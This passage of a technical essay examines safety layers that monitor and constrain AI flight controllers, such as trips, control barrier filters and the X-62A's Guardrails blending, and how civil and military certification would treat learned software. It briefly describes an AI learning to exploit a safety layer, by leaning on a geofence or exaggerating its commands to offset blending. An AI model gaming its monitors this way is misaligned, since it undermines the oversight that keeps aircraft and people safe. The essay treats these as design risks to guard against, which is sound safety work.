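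A trip must be set far enough below the load limit to leave time to act. Suppose again that a faulty command starts to build the load from 1 g towards 15 g, with a half-second lag. If the trip acts at 6.8 g, the simulator's limit in 2001, the load reaches that level after 0.27 seconds and would pass 9 g about 0.16 seconds later. That is enough time for software to react, but not for a person. A trip set at 8.5 g would leave only 0.04 seconds. The X-62A's margin therefore keeps the AI from using about a quarter of the F-16's normal maximum load. This restriction works well for a test aircraft but poorly for an AI that has to fight near the aircraft's limits, because each trip ends the manoeuvre.

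The Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* cites 30 years of demonstrated safety protections as a reason to use the aircraft for more than research. AI agents have flown the X-62 only since 2022, so most of that record comes from flights under other controllers. According to the UK Defence Journal, the next upgrade will add a radar and modern data links. The safety trips would not catch bad data from these, just as they would not catch it from the infrared pod.

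### Filters that choose the nearest safe command

A gentler kind of layer leaves the AI connected and changes its command only as much as safety requires. It relies on a control barrier function, a number *h* that measures the remaining safety margin. The number is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter allows *h* to shrink, but only at a limited rate:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

The smaller the margin, the more slowly it is allowed to shrink. At worst it decays as *h*₀e^(−γ*t*), where *h*₀ is the starting margin, so it never reaches zero.

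*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* uses a γ of 0.1 per second. If *h* is the distance to a boundary, the aircraft may then approach at up to 100 metres a second when it is 1,000 metres away, and up to 50 metres a second when it is 500 metres away. At the paper's simulated speed of 161 metres a second, the rule would start to restrict a head-on approach about 1.6 kilometres from the boundary.

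If the AI's command already satisfies the rule, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the nearest command that does. Which command is nearest depends on how the designers compare different kinds of change. In the paper's main simulations, changing the forward acceleration by 6 metres per second squared counted the same as changing the roll rate by 34° a second or the pitch rate by 6° a second.

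A badly chosen *h* can produce a command that is safe in the model but that the aircraft cannot fly. The paper's first version of *h* included the aircraft's position and velocity but not its bank angle, so the filter could not account for how rolling into a turn would help. When the simulated aircraft approached a geofence, a virtual boundary in the sky, the filter commanded it to slow down and stop in mid-air. The simple model allowed this because it ignored the speed a wing needs to produce lift. After the turning rate was added to *h*, the aircraft turned left to avoid another aircraft and right to stay inside two geofences.

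The paper also tested this version on a more detailed model of the X-62A, built from flight data. A neural network flew the simulated aircraft straight and level towards another aircraft, and the filter changed the network's stick-level commands in time to avoid a collision. In this one encounter, the filter protected the more realistic aircraft even though it used a very simple model of flight.

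The result gives little evidence about whether the filter can protect the flight envelope. The simulation stopped if the aircraft exceeded its limits on angle of attack, load factor or surface movement, and the team tuned the filter by hand to avoid this. The mathematical guarantee also assumes unlimited control inputs, but a real tail can move only so far. The paper leaves limits on angle of attack to future work, although an AI that bypasses the F-16's own protection needs these limits most.

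### How Guardrails blends two commands

Guardrails, the safety program that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62A, instead mixes the requested command with a backup command. It gives the backup more weight as the safety margin shrinks.

Blending needs only the margin, so it takes less computing than an optimising filter, which searches for the nearest safe command. When the margin depends on a simulated manoeuvre, an optimising filter also has to calculate how a small change in the present state would alter the predicted path. For a model with *n* state variables, that usually means solving *n*² extra equations alongside the simulation. Guardrails' model has eight state variables, so it would need 64 extra equations.

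The backup is a level 180° turn in whichever direction is shorter. At a bank angle φ and a speed *V*, its radius is *V*²/(*g* tan φ). At 400 knots:

- A 45° bank requires about 1.4 g and gives a radius of 4.3 kilometres.
- A 75° bank requires about 3.9 g and gives a radius of 1.2 kilometres.

A harder backup turn lets the aircraft fly much closer to a geofence before the safety layer has to act, but it also puts more strain on anyone on board.

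Guardrails repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's present state. The margin *h* is the smallest safety margin anywhere along the simulated path, including a check that the aircraft completes the turn. The safe set contains every state where *h* is zero or more, because from there the aircraft can still escape by starting the turn immediately. The command sent to the aircraft is

*k* = (1 − λ)*k*d + λ*k*b, with λ = exp(−β max(0, *h*))

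where *k*d is the requested command and *k*b is the backup command. The constant β controls how late and how suddenly the backup takes over. Suppose an AI requests 6 g and the backup turn needs 1.4 g:

| Margin *h* | Backup's share λ (β = 1) | Load commanded (β = 1) | Load commanded (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 5.4 g | 6.0 g |
| 1 | 0.37 | 4.3 g | 5.8 g |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 2.2 g | 3.5 g |
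| 0 | 1 | 1.4 g | 1.4 g |

With β = 3, the AI keeps nearly all its control until the margin is small, then loses it quickly.

The formula treats helpful and harmful requests the same way. If the AI requests 6 g to turn away from the geofence at *h* = 0.2, it gets only 2.2 g at first. In Guardrails, the AI regains control as the margin grows. An optimising filter would allow the 6 g turn if it increased the margin.

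An AI might also learn to exaggerate its requests to make up for the blending. To get 4 g at *h* = 0.2, it would have to request almost 16 g. The proof behind Guardrails assumes that requests stay within a fixed range, so designers need to cap each request before blending it.

### What happened in flight

The 14 test points took five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot flew them all, although Guardrails can also accept commands from an AI.

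Guardrails kept the commanded load between 0.2 and 4 g in the load tests by cutting requests outside that range to the nearest limit, without blending. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured load passed the limit by a fraction of a g. The team's model treated the load as a simple lag that never overshoots, but the real aircraft did overshoot. A slightly lower limit on the command or a better model could remove the excess.

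The team set an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to fly through the ceiling and then the floor, and the aircraft stayed between them. The pilot kept at least some control throughout, but the aircraft bobbed gently near the limits as the pilot and the backup pushed in opposite directions. Giving the backup a larger share of control would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less. The safety layer also began to act well before the aircraft reached the floor.

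In the first geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary, and Guardrails gradually turned the aircraft until it was flying alongside. The pilot then tried to roll towards the boundary for about 25 seconds. By then the backup had almost all the control, and the aircraft stayed on the safe side. Other tests combined the geofence with the altitude and load limits. In one, the pilot tried to cross the boundary twice, and the aircraft banked to 75° in one direction and later 75° in the other. Another lasted ten minutes, and the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits.

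These flights are good evidence that blending can work on a full-size fighter, but 14 successes in 14 attempts are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in five. Flights with a human pilot are also a limited test of a layer meant for AI. An AI policy might reverse its commands many times a second, as Van Hamersveld and colleagues' policy did with the rudder. Such rapid reversals are likely to expose aircraft behaviour that a simple model leaves out.

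Guardrails does not protect against a stall, because its model treats the aircraft as a single point with an angle of attack of zero. The X-62A lost speed rapidly in some tests, and Singletary and colleagues suggest that adding limits on angle of attack and pitch could help prevent this. Guardrails currently adds limits on top of an existing flight control system but can't replace that system's envelope protection.

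### A layer beneath surface commands

Like the F-16's limiter, a safety layer protects only against commands that enter above it. Guardrails works on load factor and roll rate, so an AI that sent tail angles directly to the actuators would bypass it. Hobbs and colleagues describe a nested design with a separate layer at each level, from the mission plan down to the control loop that stabilises the aircraft. An AI connected to the control surfaces would need the innermost layer, even if there were protection at higher levels.

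An F-16's normal control law could serve as the backup. It would calculate its own control-surface movements while the AI flew, and a monitor would switch to it when the aircraft came too close to a limit. The difficulty is how early the monitor would have to switch.

In the earlier simplified model of an unstable aircraft, full nose-down tail can correct an error in angle of attack of up to about 14°. Suppose the AI is holding the tail fully nose-up and the backup takes τ seconds to respond. The monitor must switch before the error reaches

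*x* = (20/*a*)(2e^(−*a*τ) − 1)

where, as before, 20 is the tail's effect in degrees a second and *a* is the error's growth rate, about 1.39 per second. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the limit drops from 14° to about 11°. With 0.2 seconds, it drops to about 7°.

Fast software can keep that delay short, but the tail also takes time to move. *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection* (Catak, Altunkaya and colleagues, 2024) uses an F-16 model whose tail can travel 25° each way at up to 60° a second, so moving it from fully nose-up to fully nose-down takes at least 0.83 seconds. In the simplified model, if the tail moves steadily, the monitor has to switch before the error reaches about 2.7°, even if the software responds instantly.

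A monitor that only reacted to the AI's actions would therefore have to interrupt the AI very early. A better layer would also limit the tail angle in advance, allowing less nose-up travel as the aircraft approached its limits. The AI would keep its fine control of small movements but lose some of the tail's power.

*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) describes a layer one level higher, where the commands are pitch rates. It uses control barrier functions to keep an automatic recovery from stalling or overloading the aircraft. The method converts the load limit into an angle of attack and applies whichever limit is stricter. In the earlier F-16 example, the stricter limit would be the angle-of-attack limit at the original speed and the load limit at the higher speed.

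This is closer to conventional envelope protection than Guardrails is. However, the conversion assumes level wings, because the recovery rolls the aircraft upright. A layer for a dogfighting AI would have to work at any bank angle, and would still need a control law below it to turn the pitch rate into tail movements.

### Sensors, models and backups

A safety layer can act on false data, as the flight envelope protection did on the Lufthansa flight from Bilbao. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that each component is still sending signals and that its readings are reasonable. Checking only whether readings were within a normal range would have missed the Lufthansa fault, because the frozen reading was an ordinary angle of attack. The layer would also need to compare the reading with the aircraft's pitch and flight path.

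Auto GCAS stays inactive if a system it depends on has failed, because a false attitude reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. Staying inactive makes sense when a pilot is flying and can still avoid the ground. If the safety layer is the only protection beneath an AI, its failure should disconnect the AI as well.

The layer's model also has to match the aircraft, and ice, damage or an uneven weapons load can change how the aircraft responds. Designers can allow for this by requiring the backup to work across a range of possible errors, but a wider range makes the safe set smaller. In the earlier 60° dive, a 9 g pull-out needs about 1,700 feet. To allow for a 10% error in that figure, the layer would have to start the pull-out 170 feet higher, or about a quarter of a second sooner. Losing a quarter of a second matters little in a dive, but it could matter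 a lot in a manoeuvre that lasts only a second.

Finally, the backup has to work from the state the aircraft is in. Auto GCAS doesn't start a recovery at an excessive angle of attack or when the aircraft is too slow. Guardrails' backup turn assumes the aircraft is upright, with less than 90° of bank, although fighters often fly upside down in combat. Neither manoeuvre would help in a deep stall.

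Learned backups might work from more starting states. *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a policy to recover a simulated jet trainer from loss of control. The paper reports that the policy covered more of these situations than earlier methods, and that experts from the aircraft's manufacturer judged its manoeuvres better than those of classical controllers. The policy has not flown the real aircraft.

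A backup is meant to be the part that can be trusted, but Hobbs and colleagues describe a way to use a learned backup without having to trust it. The learned program only proposes an escape path. A conventional simulation checks the path, and the computer stores it if it is safe. If a later proposal fails the check, the aircraft follows the last stored path. The simulation and the sensors still have to be right.

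### False alarms

A safety layer with wider margins misses fewer real dangers but interrupts safe flying more often. One pilot told researchers studying Auto GCAS that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The system's designers let pilots choose between normal margins and smaller ones for flying close to the ground.

Operators might switch off a safety layer that trips falsely too often, even though the AI itself wouldn't do so out of annoyance. With more than 200 monitored limits, even rare false trips add up. If each of 200 limits caused a false trip once in 10,000 flight hours, independently of the others, the aircraft would have one about every 50 hours. That rate may be acceptable on a test aircraft, where the safety pilot can take over and try again, but a false trip on an uncrewed fighter in combat could cause the loss of the aircraft.

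An unnecessary intervention can also be dangerous. Close to another aircraft, a sudden pull away from the ground could cause a collision. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that accounts for the ground and other aircraft together and selects a manoeuvre that avoids both. This can work better than two separate layers, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

Training the AI with the layer in place could reduce the number of interventions, because the AI would learn how the layer changes its commands. But it could also learn to rely on the layer, for example by flying at a geofence and waiting for the layer to turn the aircraft. A penalty for each intervention would discourage this, though too large a penalty could make the AI overly cautious. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the best way to include such layers in training is an open research question.

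### Learned envelope protection

Another option is to train the protection itself. Conventional limiters take a lot of work to tune across the whole flight envelope. Catak and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a limiter for a simulated F-16. A small network took the aircraft's load factor, angle of attack, rotation and other measurements as input and produced a corrective pitch rate to counter excessive commands.

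The team compared it with a conventional limiter they had designed themselves:

| Command | Conventional limiter | Learned limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch up at 25° a second | Stayed within limits; followed the command better at first | Stayed within limits; followed the command better later |
| Pitch down at 10° a second | Stayed within limits | Stayed within limits; followed the command slightly better |
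| Roll at 60° a second while pitch reverses from up to down | Exceeded limits | Stayed within limits |

The third result is the most interesting, because conventional limiters can struggle when an aircraft rolls and pitches at the same time. It doesn't mean that the learned limiter would work better than the one on a real F-16, which engineers have refined over decades.

The team then tried 71 constant pitch commands. The strongest nose-down command briefly took the aircraft past its negative limit, but the team accepted this because they counted only violations of at least two seconds as failures. That threshold is too lenient for a structural limit, because the faulty command in the earlier example used up the whole safety margin in about 1.1 seconds.

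When Catak and colleagues added rolling to these tests, the angle of attack and load factor oscillated, and the limiter failed in two cases. They attribute the oscillation to the lack of roll commands in training, which led the network to give little weight to its information about rolling. All the training flights also started level, at the same speed and altitude. More varied training might fix these failures, but engineers would still have to find any other gaps by testing.

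Such a limiter could sit above a conventional one and soften an AI's requests near the edge of the flight envelope. The conventional limiter would still act if the network made a mistake.

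## How does the choice change what must be proved before the aircraft may fly?

Civil regulators base the amount of proof a system needs on the worst thing its failure could do. If certified protection stands between an AI and the control surfaces, many of the AI's mistakes cannot overload or stall the aircraft, so its builders have less to prove. Other dangers remain, such as flying into the ground. If the AI can bypass that protection, its builders have to prove the AI as thoroughly as the flight controls, and no regulator has yet accepted a method for doing that with learned software.

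### The worst effect sets the standard

For large aeroplanes, the FAA, in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives a highest acceptable rate for each class of failure:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, discomfort | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
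| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, even if it is very unlikely.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore set a target of one severe accident per 10 million hours for all systems together. To make this workable, they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, or one per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to fly a billion hours.

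EASA plans to apply the same figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. For the smallest piston-engined aeroplanes, FAA guidance allows a catastrophic failure rate of one per million hours.

These rates work well for parts that wear out, but software doesn't, so developers instead follow a process that gets stricter as the possible effect of an error gets worse. The levels run from A, for software that could cause a catastrophe, to E, for software with no effect on safety. DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, has 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. Developers have to trace the code back to written requirements. At level A, their tests must also show that each condition in every decision can change that decision's result.

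A neural network can pass such tests without anyone learning much about how it flies. Its code is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions with few decisions, so a few test cases can exercise every line. Its behaviour comes from thousands or millions of learned numbers, and nobody can trace any one of them to a requirement such as "do not stall".

### How the connection changes the burden

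Suppose an AI on an airliner mistakenly requests 5 g. If the request enters at the stick, the flight envelope protection holds the aircraft to 2.5 g, so the AI can overload the structure only if the protection fails too. If the AI makes such a request once in 1,000 hours, and the protection fails to stop one request in a million, the AI overloads the structure once in a billion hours. If the AI commands the elevator directly, it has to make this mistake a million times less often to reach the same rate.

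The multiplication works only if the two failures are independent. A frozen sensor could both mislead the AI and disable the protection. If one in 1,000 of the AI's bad requests had such a shared cause, both would fail together about once in a million hours, 1,000 times too often. Builders therefore have to show that the AI and the protection don't share sensors, power supplies or computers whose failure could defeat both.

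The same reasoning applies to the software levels. ARP4754, the industry standard for developing aircraft systems, covers cases where a catastrophe requires errors in two independent parts. Developers can then build one part to level A and the other to a level as low as C, if the second part alone can cause nothing worse than a major failure. With level A protection beneath it, an AI might qualify for level C for the risk of overloading the aircraft. An AI that bypasses the protection needs level A because no independent part limits its errors.

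A human pilot can also reduce what the builder must prove, but only if there is enough time to act. The FAA accepts a crew's response as part of the proof if pilots will recognise the problem and can reasonably be expected to deal with it in time. In the earlier example, a faulty surface command took the aircraft past 9 g in 0.42 seconds, so a builder could not count on the pilot to prevent it. A wrong heading in cruise might leave the pilot several minutes to correct it.

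Certified protection removes some hazards from the AI's account and leaves others:

| AI failure | With certified protection below the AI | With a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Requests too much load or too high an angle of attack | The protection stops it | The AI must never do it |
| Reverses the rudder repeatedly | The control law stops it, if engineers designed it to | The AI must never do it |
| Holds a load that the pilot cannot tolerate | Needs a separate limit | Needs a separate limit |
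| Flies into the ground or another aircraft | Needs a separate guard, or a pilot with time to act | Needs the same, and the guard must be able to override surface commands |
| Runs out of fuel or lands in the wrong place | Needs a separate check, or a pilot with time to act | Needs the same |

Flying into the ground is the most serious remaining hazard. An AI that descends at 1,500 feet a minute from 3,000 feet above the ground hits it two minutes later, at 1 g and well below the stall angle. If no pilot or other system can prevent that, the AI still needs level A, even with perfect envelope protection beneath it. Builders can lower the requirement only by adding an independent safeguard against each catastrophic mistake the AI could make. In *Design for Validation*, NASA researchers Johnson and Butler make the general point that formal proof is practical only for a system whose designers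 planned for it.

### Why test flying cannot supply the proof

Builders might hope to avoid these questions by flying the AI until its record speaks for itself. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, known as the 95% upper bound:

λ = ln(20)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*

To show a failure rate below one per billion hours, the AI would have to fly about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to do this. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. If the failure were classed as hazardous, 30 million hours without one would be enough, and if it were classed as major, 300,000 would be.

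The X-62A's agents flew for a little over 17 hours in December 2022. Even if nothing in those flights counts as a failure, the upper bound on their failure rate is about one every six hours. Retraining also restarts the count of flight hours, because the new version may fail where the old one did not.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the ways around this problem and found none sufficient. One is to fix each error as testing reveals it and extrapolate the improvement. They did this with data from six programs. Even if the trend continued, finding the last error that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

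Another idea is to run three separately written programs and take a majority vote. If each fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But suppose the true rate of joint failures is one in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show none, and the builders would believe the system was over 300 times safer than it was. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Three AIs trained in the same simulator could easily learn the same errors from it.

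Faster simulation is more promising now than in 1993. Butler and Finelli doubted that testers could run a flight control program much faster than real time, because such programs tended to use all the computing power available. A small neural network uses very little. If 1,000 computers each simulated flight 1,000 times faster than real time, they would complete three billion hours in about four months. But this would only measure how often the AI fails in the simulator. To apply the result to a real aircraft, the builders would also have to show that the simulator leaves out almost nothing that could cause a crash, even events that occur once in a billion hours.

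Testing can still support more modest claims. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Supporting a claim of one failure in 1,000 hours takes only 3,000 hours without a failure, which a small fleet could fly in a year. The AI needed that rate in the earlier example with protection beneath it. The protection must still meet its own much stricter requirement, but it is small and fixed enough for engineers to analyse directly.

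### Rules and drafts for learned software

As of December 2026, neither the FAA nor EASA has a finished set of rules for certifying a learned system that flies an aircraft. The FAA intends to work mostly within its existing regulations. Its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) divides automated tasks into four categories, according to whether the automation can do the task alone, whether a pilot has to supervise it and whether a pilot could do it instead. In the most demanding category, "autonomous", the pilot has no means of doing the task, so the automation has to handle every possible operating condition. The category helps determine how reliable the system must be. The framework treats AI as one form of automation and does not explain how to show that a neural network meets the reliability requirement.

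The most detailed technical work is *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft joint standard by the industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. The draft covers only supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. Developers also can't use it for anything above level C. For now, it therefore excludes the agents on the X-62A, which learned by trial and error. It would also exclude any AI that needed level A because it could bypass the protection.

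The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026 after working through about 1,800 comments on an earlier ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target date of 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. A separate study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

EASA's guidance goes further, although most of it is not yet binding. EASA divides AI into levels by the human's role. At level 2, the AI can act under a person's oversight, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. EASA's March 2024 concept paper covers machine learning up to level 2. EASA already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design. In June 2026, it proposed a new edition that adds reinforcement learning and level 3, and it accepted comments until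 12 August.

EASA is developing formal rules separately. In November 2025, it proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to each area of aviation.

EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation regulators in September that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". But the June proposal may give some credit for accidents that an AI prevents. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary, a system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for a software level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic. If that exclusion is kept, an AI that directly controls an airliner's control surfaces could not use the credit.

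ASTM F3269 instead uses run-time assurance, which shifts most of the proof from the AI to the monitor and the backup. ASTM, another standards body, published it for drones in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. The standard is voluntary, and a builder can rely on it only if the regulator agrees. Builders would also still have to work out how to make a monitor and backup fast enough for an AI that moves the tail directly.

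Smaller aircraft may face new requirements too. ASTM's *WK98413* (2026), a draft now being voted on, addresses complex technology in lower-level aircraft that are currently exempt from the development process described above.

### What a military authority can accept

Military aircraft don't need a civil certificate. The US Air Force approves its own aircraft, and its officials can accept a risk that a civil regulator would refuse. Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability. The combined rating determines who may accept the risk. A programme manager may accept a medium risk, but a high one needs the approval of the service's senior acquisition official. A hazard that could kill someone remains at least a medium risk, however unlikely it is, unless engineers eliminate it.

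Losing an aircraft can still count as catastrophic with no pilot aboard, because the standard puts any loss of $10 million or more in that category, which would include many uncrewed fighters. But an official can decide that losing one over an empty range is worth the knowledge gained, and can limit the approval to that range. Civil certification has no equivalent for an aircraft that carries paying passengers.

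Accepting more risk reduces the amount of testing needed, though the requirement is still demanding. An air force willing to lose one uncrewed aircraft to AI errors every 100,000 hours would need 300,000 failure-free hours to show by testing alone that the AI met that standard. If it accepted one loss every 1,000 hours, it would need 3,000. The X-62A's AI flights relied on the safety trips and the safety pilot instead of such a record.

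### Pilots and developers disagree about the AI's role

*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper by the European and international federations of pilots' associations (ECA and IFALPA), argues that an AI should only offer options, with its reasons and its confidence in each, and never command the aircraft directly. The pilot should choose an option, start any action and be able to override any automation that takes input from the AI. The federations also want regulators to certify AI to the same standard as any other aircraft system, and consider "black box" systems unsuitable for use on board.

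This position would rule out both an AI that flies through the stick and one that bypasses the envelope protection. An override is easier to provide when the AI flies through the stick, because the pilot may have time to use it. The options-only requirement is harder to defend as a rule for every case. Taken literally, it would stop a learned system from landing the aircraft after the pilot lost consciousness, when nobody could choose an option.

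Reliable Robotics, a Californian company automating the single-engine Cessna Caravan utility aircraft, takes nearly the opposite view of the pilot's role. It wants automation to fly every phase of a flight while a remote pilot supervises. The company argues that this would prevent most fatal accidents, because most result from loss of control or flying into terrain. In 2023 the FAA accepted the company's certification plan, which relies on existing rules without special conditions or exemptions.

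The company has a commercial interest in this argument, and the finished system still needs approval after a plan is accepted. Its system uses conventional software for flight control, so it largely avoids the pilots' objection to black boxes. The case shows that a builder can seek approval for much more automation without first working out how to certify a neural network.

### Leaving the certified software alone

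Anyone who modifies a certified aircraft must at least assess how the change affects the existing safety evidence. According to the FAA, this may lead only to a statement that the old evidence still applies, or it may lead to a new programme of analysis and testing. Builders therefore have a strong reason to connect an AI where the pilot's commands enter and leave everything below that point unchanged, as the VENOM team did with the F-16's core software.

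However, the old evidence may not cover everything an AI can do. Engineers tested the control law with human pilots, who can't reverse the stick 25 times a second, as an AI sending 50 commands a second could. A simple filter between the AI and the control law could limit how quickly the commands change, to keep them within the range the original tests covered.

The main drawback arises when the certified software lacks a function the AI needs. Builders can often add the function outside that software. VENOM's auto-throttle is separate from the control law, and a limit on how long the AI may hold a high load could also be added above it. These additions need their own safety assessment, but they don't change the control law.

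A function is harder to certify if it has to move the surfaces in a way the control law forbids, such as rocking an F-16 out of a deep stall. Engineers could write a recovery mode into the control law, but they would have to reassess and retest level A software. Or they could let the AI operate the existing manual pitch override electrically, through a relay that works only at extreme angles of attack. The relay and its angle check would become safety-critical, because a fault could remove the protection in normal flight. But both would have only a few states, so engineers could test them all.
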